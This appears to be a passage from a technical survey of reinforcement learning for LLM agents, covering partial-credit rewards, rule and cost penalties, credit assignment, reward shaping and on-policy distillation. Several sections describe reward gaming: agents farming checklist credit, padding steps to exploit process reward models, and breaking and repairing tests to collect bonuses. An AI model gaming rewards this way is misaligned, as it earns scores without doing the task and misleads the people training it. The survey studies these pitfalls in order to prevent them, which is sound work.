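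Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations can raise the success rate before RL begins, although errors in imitation can compound over many turns. Xi and colleagues skipped this step. They limited the number of turns at the start of training, then raised the limit in stages, so the agent first learned basic skills on tasks it could finish quickly and later had more turns to explore. Open models of about 7 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5-7B, gained 33.65 points on average over five kinds of task, including web navigation, search and games. They matched or beat some much larger commercial models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. The method depends on having enough easy tasks to learn from first, because a turn limit doesn't make long tasks shorter.

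### Partial credit

When agents rarely succeed, another option is to reward partial success. The table compares four rewards for a task with five requirements and a rule against changing a certain file. The third reward is Mehta and Chen's formula for document questions, $(c+0.5a)/1.5$, where $c$ is the share of requirements met and $a$ is 1 if the agent met all of them. The fourth is their reward for office tasks, which drops to $0.25c-0.25$ if the agent changes something it should have left alone.

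| Attempt | All or nothing, rule included | Share met | Share with bonus | Share with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meets four | 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Meets all five, changes the file | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-or-nothing rewards suit software, where a repair that passes most tests may still leave the program broken. But they give an attempt that nearly succeeded the same score as one that did nothing. Rewarding the share of requirements met distinguishes the two, but makes the last requirement worth no more than the first. With the bonus for meeting every requirement, the last one met adds 0.47 and each of the others adds 0.13.

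Dumitru and colleagues used the plain share. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks that required several tools, such as calendars, email and customer databases. Each task had a rubric, and a Claude model judged which items the agent had met. The reward was the share of essential items. They tested the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rubric items | 23.5% | 30.4% |
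| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

Before training, the model often reached the step limit without declaring itself finished. After training, it ended most attempts itself, and fewer of its tool calls failed.

Dumitru and colleagues argue that a reward for complete success would have given no signal on the more than 85 percent of attempts that fall short. This somewhat overstates the problem, because GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a failed attempt still provides signal if another in its group succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 15 percent chance of success, only 27 percent of groups of 8 would contain no success. The real figure is probably higher, since successes tend to concentrate on the easier tasks. Dumitru and colleagues report no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so the contribution of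 partial credit is unknown.

Partial credit can also reward an agent for following the right steps on the wrong item. In one attempt that Dumitru and colleagues describe, the agent had to find the earliest-resolved billing ticket, see who wrote the first comment on it and check when that person last logged in. The correct ticket was 48, but the agent chose ticket 46 and carried out the remaining steps on it. A rubric item for looking up the comment's author could still give the agent credit.

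A model may therefore keep gaining partial credit without completing more tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that RL on simulated tool-use tasks raised a smaller NVIDIA model's MCP Atlas score from 48 to 56. With further training, coverage kept rising, but the official score, which counts only tasks above a threshold, did not.

A guide from NVIDIA recommends starting with a reward of 1 or 0 and adding intermediate rewards only if they measure real progress. Its example for a coding agent gives 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing some of the tests and 1.0 for completing the task. An agent could earn 0.6 without finishing the task, and the guide warns that too many intermediate rewards teach the agent to satisfy a checklist instead of doing the task. It advises developers to score 50 to 100 outputs before training and compare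 the scores with their own judgment.

### Penalties for harm and cost

An agent can do everything it was asked and still cause damage along the way. In the table above, changing the file doesn't lower the reward if the reward only counts requirements met. Under Mehta and Chen's rule, the agent loses the whole reward for changing the file. An attempt that meets two of the five requirements and changes the file gets −0.15, which is less than an attempt that does nothing gets.

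Their results suggest that such rules matter. On AutomationBench, a test of office work built by other developers, the model trained on office tasks broke at least one rule in 32.5 percent of tasks, down from 37.3 percent before training. A model trained on questions about documents, without such penalties, completed more tasks than before, but the share in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent. The penalties may not be the only cause, because the two runs differed in many other ways and an agent that does more has more opportunities to break rules.

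Tool calls and tokens cost money, and a reward based only on success doesn't discourage using more of them. On the eleven benchmarks where Mehta and Chen counted tokens, the trained models used 1.23 to 2.07 times as many per attempt as the original model. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the models doing more work per task.

Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each tool call, but they have to choose its size carefully. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per call, and the reward before penalties is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success with 20 calls then gets 0.80 and one with 40 calls gets 0.60, as intended. But in a group where every attempt fails, an agent that gives up after 2 calls gets −0.02 and one that tries for 50 calls gets −0.50. The update then trains the model to give up early on hard tasks.

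GRPO adds another difficulty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose each call is penalized and all eight attempts succeed, four with 20 calls and four with 21. The shorter attempts get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Four successes and four failures would get the same advantages, so saving one call counts as much as solving the task. Mehta and Chen didn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward produced only small differences in advantage.

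Applying a length penalty only to successful attempts would prevent the agent from learning to give up. Mehta and Chen did almost the reverse in their run on single written answers. They penalised very long answers only if they scored no better than their group's average, so the model could still write at length when this helped. For office tasks, they applied a penalty of up to 0.1 for long reasoning within a turn. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a low-effort mode that users can choose for shorter reasoning. Only 1 to 2 percent of the RL prompts used this mode, and for those the reward depended on length as well as correctness.

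### Large training runs in 2026

Post-training for Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, began with SFT on more than 7 million examples, many of them recordings of stronger models at work with tools. Three stages of RL followed:

1. **Many environments at once.** The model trained on 37 datasets in 21 environments, including mathematics, code, safety, conversation with tools and use of a terminal. Verifiers supplied much of the reward, with rubrics for complex instructions and a reward model trained on human preferences.
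2. **Software repair.** Episodes followed the steps above, with a reward of 1 or 0 from the tests.
3. **Human preferences.** The reward model was the main grader in this last stage.

In the first stage, each update used 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts. NVIDIA's guide gives the total as about 1.2 million rollouts, enough for roughly 290 updates of that size. The team removed prompts that the model always answered correctly after SFT and sorted the rest by difficulty. They trained software repair in a separate stage because its episodes took much longer and would have delayed the others.

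In part of the agentic training, which covered search, terminal use and similar tasks, NVIDIA trained the model on individual turns from recorded expert trajectories instead of complete episodes. It used turns where the model's choice of action was uncertain, and rewarded an action if it was equivalent to the expert's. This takes much less compute than running every episode to its end, but the reward depends on matching the expert rather than on completing the task.

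The software updated the weights while agents were still working, so one trajectory could contain text from more than one version of the model. To limit the mismatch, the machines that generated text were never more than one update behind.

NVIDIA's later models combined these stages. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) describes a single stage of RL with verifiable rewards that covered software engineering, office work, search, mathematics and chat, using a batch size of 8,192. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a stage that also includes human preferences, in which the software sends each attempt to the verifier or reward model for its environment. This stage prepares the model for the training of specialised teachers.

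Mehta and Chen, of the data company Surge AI, used Nemotron 3.5 Super to study one kind of task at a time. They trained a separate small set of added weights on each of five datasets, with no SFT. The table gives one benchmark score for each run, in percent.

| Training tasks | Turn limit | Reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 250 | All hidden tests pass | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
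| Office work | 200 | Share met, with rules | AutomationBench | 14.8 | 27.5 |
| Reading charts | 50 | Correct answer | Chartography | 39.4 | 50.6 |
| Questions about documents | 20 | Share with bonus | GDP.pdf | 10.4 | 24.2 |
| Written constraints | 1 | Share with bonus | MultiChallenge | 58.3 | 66.6 |

In the chart run, the model learned to measure charts with code, but its ability to read them unaided hardly changed. Its score on Chartography rose by 11.2 points with tools for running code and enlarging parts of the image, but by only 0.2 points without them.

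Some of the skill also depends on the harness. After the software run, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 6.3 points in a harness used for training, but by only 1.6 in a different one, which is within the margin of error. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, the score didn't improve. NVIDIA had tried to prevent this dependence by imitating the tools of several harnesses during training. The finished Nemotron 3 Super still solved more SWE-bench tasks with OpenHands, the harness its training was built on, than with Codex (60.5 versus 53.7 percent).

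The two groups' results also differ on whether training on one kind of task harms performance on others. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on a single environment made the model much worse at other tasks, while training on all environments together gave steady gains. Mehta and Chen found no such damage, and their document run even improved office work by 8.0 points. But they tested each model mostly on tasks close to its training data, where a loss of unrelated skills would not show.

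## Dividing credit among the steps of a long episode

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of a single reward, given at the end of an episode, each earlier action deserves. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, reports that single answers range from about 500 tokens for school word problems to 30,000 or more for competition mathematics. Agent episodes take from 10 to more than 100 turns and often exceed 100,000 tokens. Episodes in one software-repair setup averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

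Suppose an agent has ten turns to move a customer's orders to a new account, and half of all attempts succeed. In one attempt it deletes the old account at turn 3, which destroys the orders. For each turn, the table compares the change in the chance of success with the advantage GRPO computes by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Turn | Chance of success before | Chance after | Change | Episode-level advantage |
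|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reads the request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2: looks up both accounts | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3: deletes the old account | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 to 10: searches for the orders | 0 | 0 | 0 each | −0.5 each |

The episode-level advantage makes all ten turns less likely, including the useful lookup. The changes instead assign the penalty to turn 3, and they add up to −0.5, the gap between this attempt and the average.

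As in the software-repair run, such errors average out over enough attempts. If 60 percent succeed after the lookup, the lookup's average advantage is +0.1. Training may not include that many attempts, so noise remains a problem. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained on sparse episode rewards came to repeat the same safe actions. He treats this as one observed failure and notes that no general formula gives the amount of noise from the number of turns alone.

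### Learned value functions

With PPO's value function $V$, which predicts the remaining reward, the advantage of a step is

$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward received at that step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Most implementations blend this one-step estimate with estimates that look further ahead, a method called generalized advantage estimation. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the blend. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage relies on the next prediction, which may be wrong, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses the actual outcome, which is noisier.

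Comparisons of PPO and GRPO have given mixed results. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a simple text adventure. PPO raised its success rate from 15 to 88 percent. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, reached 51 percent, and GRPO reached 18. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, trained the same model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. There, GRPO reached 72.8 percent and PPO 54.4, but with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead.

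A value function can look accurate and still be of little use for comparing steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that its value functions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in rewards on mathematics problems, which normally indicates good training. But for most of training, when given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, they scored the best one highest little more often than chance (20 percent). One possible reason is that a network can predict rewards well by recognising hard questions, without learning which steps help. The value functions' errors also grew later in the solution, where the text was less like their training data.

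### Restarting from an intermediate step

VinePPO replaces the learned predictions with trial runs:

1. The model writes a solution, and the software splits it into reasoning steps.
2. At each boundary, the software feeds the text so far back to the model, which writes nine new continuations.
3. A verifier checks their final answers. The share that are correct is the estimated value at that point.
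4. Every token in a step gets the value after the step minus the value before it.

If 5 of 9 continuations succeed before a step and 8 of 9 succeed after it, the step's advantage is +0.33. The model does not train on the continuations, which only measure value. Nine samples give a rough estimate of each value, with a standard error of 0.17 when the true value is 0.5. But these errors average out over many solutions, while a value function's errors can be the same every time.

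VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and in two-thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. It was faster because it needed far fewer updates, even though each update took up to five times as long with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success.

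The method is much harder to use with agents. In a 64-turn episode, running nine continuations from the start of every turn would require as many turns as about 290 more episodes of that length. The software would also have to restore the files, databases and running programs to their state at each of those points, because feeding back the transcript restores only the text.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

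Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, gets information about individual steps from the attempts that GRPO already makes. Attempts at the same task start from the same state, and many of them later reach the same web page or room. GiGPO finds these repeated states, collects the actions taken from each and compares the discounted rewards that followed. It adds the resulting step advantage $A^S$ to the episode's advantage $A^E$:

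$$A(a_t)=A^E(\tau)+\omega A^S(a_t)$$

The weight $\omega$ was 1 in the experiments. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a page of search results in WebShop, a simulated online shop. One agent opens the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another agent goes to the next page of results and never finds the product. With a discount of 0.95 per turn and no division by the standard deviation, the comparison is:

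| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the first item (correct) | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Opens the second item (wrong, but recovers) | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Goes to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is right, but the wrong click still has a positive step advantage because the agent recovered from it. A larger group with more direct successes would raise the average and could make that advantage negative.

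With Qwen2.5-1.5B and the same normalisation as GRPO, GiGPO raised success from 72.8 to 86.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 56.8 to 65.0 percent on WebShop. Its extra calculation added about 0.15 percent to training time.

These environments suit the method because their states often recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of the distinct states appeared at least twice in a group of attempts. In software repair, two agents that have edited different files are no longer in the same state, so there may be little to compare. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. *TAPO* (2026) describes the grouping as a match between observations, but identical observations can hide differences, as when two agents see the same shop page with different items in their baskets.

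*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to search a large collection of software tools for the ones a task needs. A search call gets credit only if it finds a needed tool that no earlier call in the same attempt found. As in GRPO, the credit is larger when fewer attempts in the group succeeded in finding that tool. Other calls get zero credit, so the method doesn't penalize useless searches. It requires a list of the correct tools for every training task.

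### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained one on 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematics solutions. Raters marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and stopped after the first error. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 scores 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.13.

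Lightman and colleagues used these scores to choose among sampled solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. On recent science and mathematics exams, picking the highest-scoring of 100 solutions gave a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time with the process reward model and 63.8 percent with a model trained only on outcomes. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

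Human labels are expensive, so later work generated labels automatically. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by sampling continuations from it. The paper's experiments used eight continuations per step. A model trained on these labels predicts the chance of success, so it is in effect a value function.

An agent's action is often neither correct nor incorrect in itself. For example, an agent that has to comment on a page may first need to leave it to log in. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a model to predict both the chance of success after an action and how much that chance changed from the previous action. The training target for each action combines the final outcome with the model's predictions for later actions, so nobody has to restart the environment to label a step.

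In a test on WebShop, AgentPRM guided a search that tried eight actions from each of eight partial attempts at every turn and kept the eight with the highest scores. Qwen2.5-3B succeeded in 76.0 percent of tasks with AgentPRM and 57.0 percent with an outcome model. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, widening the search from two attempts and two actions to eight of each raised success from 30.5 to 62.5 percent with AgentPRM. With the outcome model, success fell from 19.5 to 8.0 percent, probably because a wider search finds more actions that this model overrates.

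Using step scores as a training reward is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies learn to exploit a process reward model's errors. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a solution with five steps scored 0.9 and a wrong step scored 0.1 gets 4.6, and adding five trivial steps scored 0.9 raises this to 9.1. Zhang describes PURE, which uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum, so padding doesn't help.

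Some methods from 2026 avoid learned step rewards. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to choose where to run additional rollouts, and the reward still comes from the outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step against the declared types of its inputs and outputs. This check is hard to exploit, but a step can have the right types and still be useless.

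### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose a software agent gets a reward of 1 for passing all four tests, plus 0.2 each time a failing test starts to pass. An agent that repairs all four gets 1.8, but one that repairs a single test, then breaks and repairs it ten more times before giving up, gets 2.2. *ELLA* (2021) cites a well-known case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle circled its goal to keep collecting rewards.

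In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The developer assigns every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as 0.2 for each passing test, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every attempt from that starting state, so the best policy does not change. In the software example with $\gamma=1$, repairing a test adds 0.2 to the reward and breaking it subtracts 0.2. When the episode ends, the agent loses any potential it has built up. The agent that repairs all four tests now gets 1 in total and the other gets 0. If the potential is the true value function, the reward for each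 step equals its advantage. Deleting the account at turn 3 would then receive a reward of $-0.6$.

Most hand-made step rewards are not potential-based, so they lack the guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still make a worse route more attractive. A bonus at every step favours long episodes. NVIDIA's example for a coding agent, which gives up to 0.6 for unfinished work, also lacks the guarantee, as do the scores of a process reward model when developers add them directly to the outcome reward. *RSPO* (2026) notes that such process rewards speed up training but can conflict with the outcome reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a language model's feedback as a reward should either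 use the potential-based form or explain why not.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and training may never reach that policy. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) notes that shaping can slow learning as well as speed it up. Shaping also does little for GRPO in its usual form, which gives a whole answer one advantage. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that the potentials of the intermediate steps then cancel, so only the final one counts. To benefit from step rewards, GRPO needs a separate advantage for each step.

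### Sparse, dense and discounted rewards

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often an agent received rewards in a text adventure, using the game's built-in intermediate rewards. Qwen2.5-7B started with a 29 percent success rate.

| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The densest rewards helped both algorithms, but PPO with medium-density rewards did no better than the untrained model. Reward frequency alone is therefore a poor predictor of improvement, and developers need to test a set of step rewards with the algorithm they plan to use.

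The guide also reports that in software repair, a model trained with GRPO scored 4.2 percent when rewarded for passing every test, barely above the untrained model's 4 percent, and 22 percent when rewarded for the share of tests passed. Both rewards appear to grade only the final result, so the gain is evidence for partial credit rather than for rewards at each step. Wang and Ammanabrolu also say they evaluate software tasks by the share of tests passed, which favours the model trained on that measure. The evaluation used only 25 tasks.

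Discounting is a simpler way to treat turns differently. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a number from 1 to 50, and the environment replied whether the hidden number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors, which favour quick successes more strongly, led the model towards about 5.6 turns ($\log_2 50$), which corresponds to binary search.

GRPO usually treats the whole interaction as one action, which fixes the discount factor at 1 and gives no incentive to finish early. Liu and colleagues instead used REINFORCE with a separate discounted return for each turn, normalised over the whole batch. This method matched or beat PPO and GRPO in all eight environments they tested and needed no value function. PPO did best on a long Sudoku task but poorly on Minesweeper. They attribute the poor result to the difficulty of learning an accurate value function.

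### When the transcript can't settle the credit

All these methods estimate what an action contributed, and some use only transcripts. Zhang proves that a transcript can be insufficient to determine even the sign of that contribution. In his example, a hidden condition has two equally likely values, the action always matches it, and the reward is always 1.

To make this concrete, suppose a log records whether an operator restarted a server or waited. The operator could see a warning light that the log doesn't mention, and restarted the server only when the light was red. The server always recovered. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

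| Light | Action in the log | Result | Other action, world 1 | Other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Restart | Recovers | Waiting fails | Waiting works |
| Green | Wait | Recovers | Restarting works | Restarting fails |

In world 1, restarting always works and waiting works half the time, so restarting raises the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. In world 2, restarting lowers the chance by 50 percentage points. We can't determine which world we are in from this log, however much data it contains.

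The example depends on the action being linked to something missing from the record. When a policy samples its actions from the recorded text alone, the choice between them is random, so comparing enough attempts with the same text reveals the average effect. The problem returns when a method compares actions using less information than the agent had. GiGPO, for instance, can group two agents on the same shop page even though one has already seen the next page and chose differently because of it.

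Restoring the environment to its state before the action solves the problem. The software runs the original action and an alternative from that state, and the same policy finishes both attempts. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, but only relative to that alternative and under that policy. A deletion may look harmless if the alternative is also bad, or if the policy is good at recovering from backups.

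Developers can save and restore a container, but they can't unsend an email or reset a live website. Some methods therefore have a language model predict how the episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently. Zhang treats these predictions as estimates that depend on the model used, and recommends checking them, along with scores from value functions and judges, against real restarts. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), evaluations still mostly measure whether whole attempts succeed, which doesn't show whether a method credited the right steps.

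A few restarts are enough to confirm a fatal mistake like the one at turn 3, but smaller effects take many more. If one action leaves a 60 percent chance of success and another leaves 50 percent, the software would need about 200 runs of each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

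## On-policy distillation, which scores every token

When an episode ends with a single reward, the training software has to estimate which tokens contributed to it. On-policy distillation avoids this by having a teacher model score every token that the student, the model being trained, writes. The student learns from its own outputs, as in RL, but with a target for every token, as in SFT. A process reward model also scores parts of an attempt, but developers have to train it for that purpose, while an ordinary language model can serve as a teacher.

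The idea is older than large language models. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which an expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes two methods that brought this idea to language models, GKD and MiniLLM, which both appeared in 2023. Alibaba's Qwen team used the approach for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

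### Reverse and forward KL

Write $\pi$ for the student's distribution over the next token and $q$ for the teacher's, both given the same text so far. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's probabilities. The forward KL averages over the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

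SFT on answers sampled from the teacher minimises the forward KL, and it does so only in contexts that the teacher's own text creates.

A simple version of on-policy distillation works like this:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass, without generating anything, and computes the probability of each token.
3. Each token $y_t$ gets the advantage $\log q(y_t)-\log\pi(y_t)$.
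4. An ordinary policy-gradient update follows.

RL software that already has a KL penalty needs only a one-line change, because the teacher takes the place of the reference model.

Take the question about the capital of Australia again, with the student's probabilities as before, and suppose the teacher gives "Sydney" only 0.01:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Push on the logit, reverse KL | Push on the logit, forward KL |
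|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.41 | +0.47 | +0.20 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| The | 0.30 | 0.39 | +0.26 | +0.31 | +0.09 |

Both losses raise the two good beginnings and lower the bad one. Imitating a single demonstration of "Canberra" had lowered "The" as well.

Forward and reverse KL differ most on tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose the teacher assigns a token probability 0.5, the student assigns it 0.001, and one other token has the remaining probability in each case. Forward KL pushes the first token's logit up by 0.499, while reverse KL pushes it up by 0.007. Reverse KL mostly reweights what the student already does, so developers usually run SFT first to make the teacher's way of answering reasonably likely.

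The pushes in the table use the whole vocabulary. If training uses only the sampled token's advantage, sampling "Sydney" lowers the probability of "Sydney" but doesn't indicate which token should replace it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this version, which needs less compute, gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compared full distributions. *Motif 3* (2026), another model report, describes a run that used only the sampled tokens, so that approach can work.

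### Bits per episode

The case for a score at every token is often put in terms of information. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.47 at 10 percent and 0.08 at 1 percent, whether the episode has 100 tokens or 100,000. The teacher's probabilities provide something new at every token, so the possible amount of information grows with the length of the episode.

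This argument considers only the number of bits, not their content. A verifier's one bit is about the task, while the teacher's many bits are about what the teacher would write, and some of those are of little use. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, found that stylistic words, such as the connectives in a chain of reasoning, could show a larger divergence than mathematical tokens and dominate the update. They had to cap each vocabulary entry's contribution to keep training stable. The blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, adds that such dense signals can add more noise and bias to each update than a verifier's reward does.

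The teacher can also be wrong and still help the student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers on problems they could and couldn't solve. Some teachers that had gone through further post-training improved the student even when the teachers failed every training problem, while others trained with the same recipe as the student improved it little even when they solved every one. In these cases the student seems to learn a way of working rather than the answers.

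### The Thinking Machines experiments

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 Thinking Machines post by Kevin Lu, argues for the method on the grounds that it takes less compute than RL. It cites the Qwen team's comparison, which started from a model that scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024 after SFT. RL raised the score to 67.6 percent using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent using 1,800.

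Lu repeated this on a smaller scale. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60 percent after SFT on 400,000 examples, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70 percent. Extrapolating from the earlier part of the SFT curve, Lu estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million examples to reach 70 percent. That would use 9 times as much compute as the distillation if the examples already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them.

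To compare the method with RL more directly, Lu trained the base model with RL for 70 steps and then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps. Lu estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, not counting the RL run that produced the teacher. Distillation needs less because it only has to copy the final strategy, whereas RL uses most of its compute to find one that works.

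The student came close to the teacher's AIME score even when it trained only on 5,120 attempts at a single math problem about a limit.

Lu also used the method to restore abilities a model had lost in further training. Qwen3-8B initially scored 85 percent on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, and 18 percent on questions about the company's internal documents. Training on a mix of documents and chat data raised the document score to 36 percent but lowered the IFEval score to 79 percent. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, on chat prompts unrelated to the documents, then raised the IFEval score to 83 percent and the document score to 41 percent.

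### Merging specialists in 2026

By 2026 developers were using the method mainly to combine specialist models into one. They trained separate specialists, for instance in mathematics, coding and conversation, each with its own rewards. A single student then attempted tasks from every area, and the specialist for that area scored the student's tokens. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, Motif 3 had seven, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, it used an earlier version of the student as a teacher for areas without a specialist.

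*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, compares the student with its two teachers. The teacher specialised in reasoning and tool use scored all mathematics and coding attempts, and the teacher specialised in helpfulness, safety and conversation scored all safety attempts. Each instruction-following attempt was scored by one of the two, picked at random. The student received no reward for completing tasks.

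| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (software work) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Researchers now disagree about whether this needs the student's own outputs. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) merged three specialists at a time into students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and ran SFT only on the teachers' successful attempts. With Qwen3-8B and three specialists in agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.0 percent of the teachers' gains and on-policy distillation recovered 99.3 percent. The distillation run took 416 GPU-hours and the SFT run took 18, not counting the time needed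 to generate the SFT data from the teachers. When they re-ran a published comparison with the same tuning and filtering, on-policy distillation's advantage shrank from 5.5 points to 0.5.

The two set-ups differ, which may explain why this looks like the reverse of Lu's result. Xie and colleagues' teachers had started from the same checkpoint as the student, so their answers were probably close to what the student would have written. Lu's SFT data came from a different model. When Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the two methods gave different results. On the agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.3 percent of the gains but lowered scores in other areas by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered 73.3 percent and lowered the other scores by 3.3 points.

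Reflection found that SFT alone did not bring Beam up to the level of both teachers, even with examples the teachers had written, but its report gives no figures. Microsoft, by contrast, relied on SFT to merge the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1. When the teachers are close to the student, well-tuned SFT is at least a serious alternative to on-policy distillation, and it takes much less compute.

How the teachers were trained may matter too. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student recovered the abilities of a finance specialist trained with RL but had trouble recovering those of tool-use and medical specialists trained with SFT. One possible reason is that SFT tends to move a model further from its starting point, so those teachers give high probability to text that the student rarely samples.

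### The same model as teacher

A teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model if it has more information. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but as the teacher it receives a solution or feedback in addition to the problem.

Zhao and colleagues used the same model as student and teacher, keeping the teacher's weights at their starting values and putting a worked solution in its prompt. The student wrote an answer without seeing the solution, and the teacher computed the probability of each token in that answer. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 37.1 percent on three sets of competition problems before training, 35.8 after SFT on the same solutions, 37.7 with GRPO and 43.4 with self-distillation. Qwen3-8B averaged 64.0 with GRPO and 64.8 with self-distillation, a negligible difference. All the GRPO and self-distillation scores are the best of several checkpoints. Self-distillation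 used far less text, with one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

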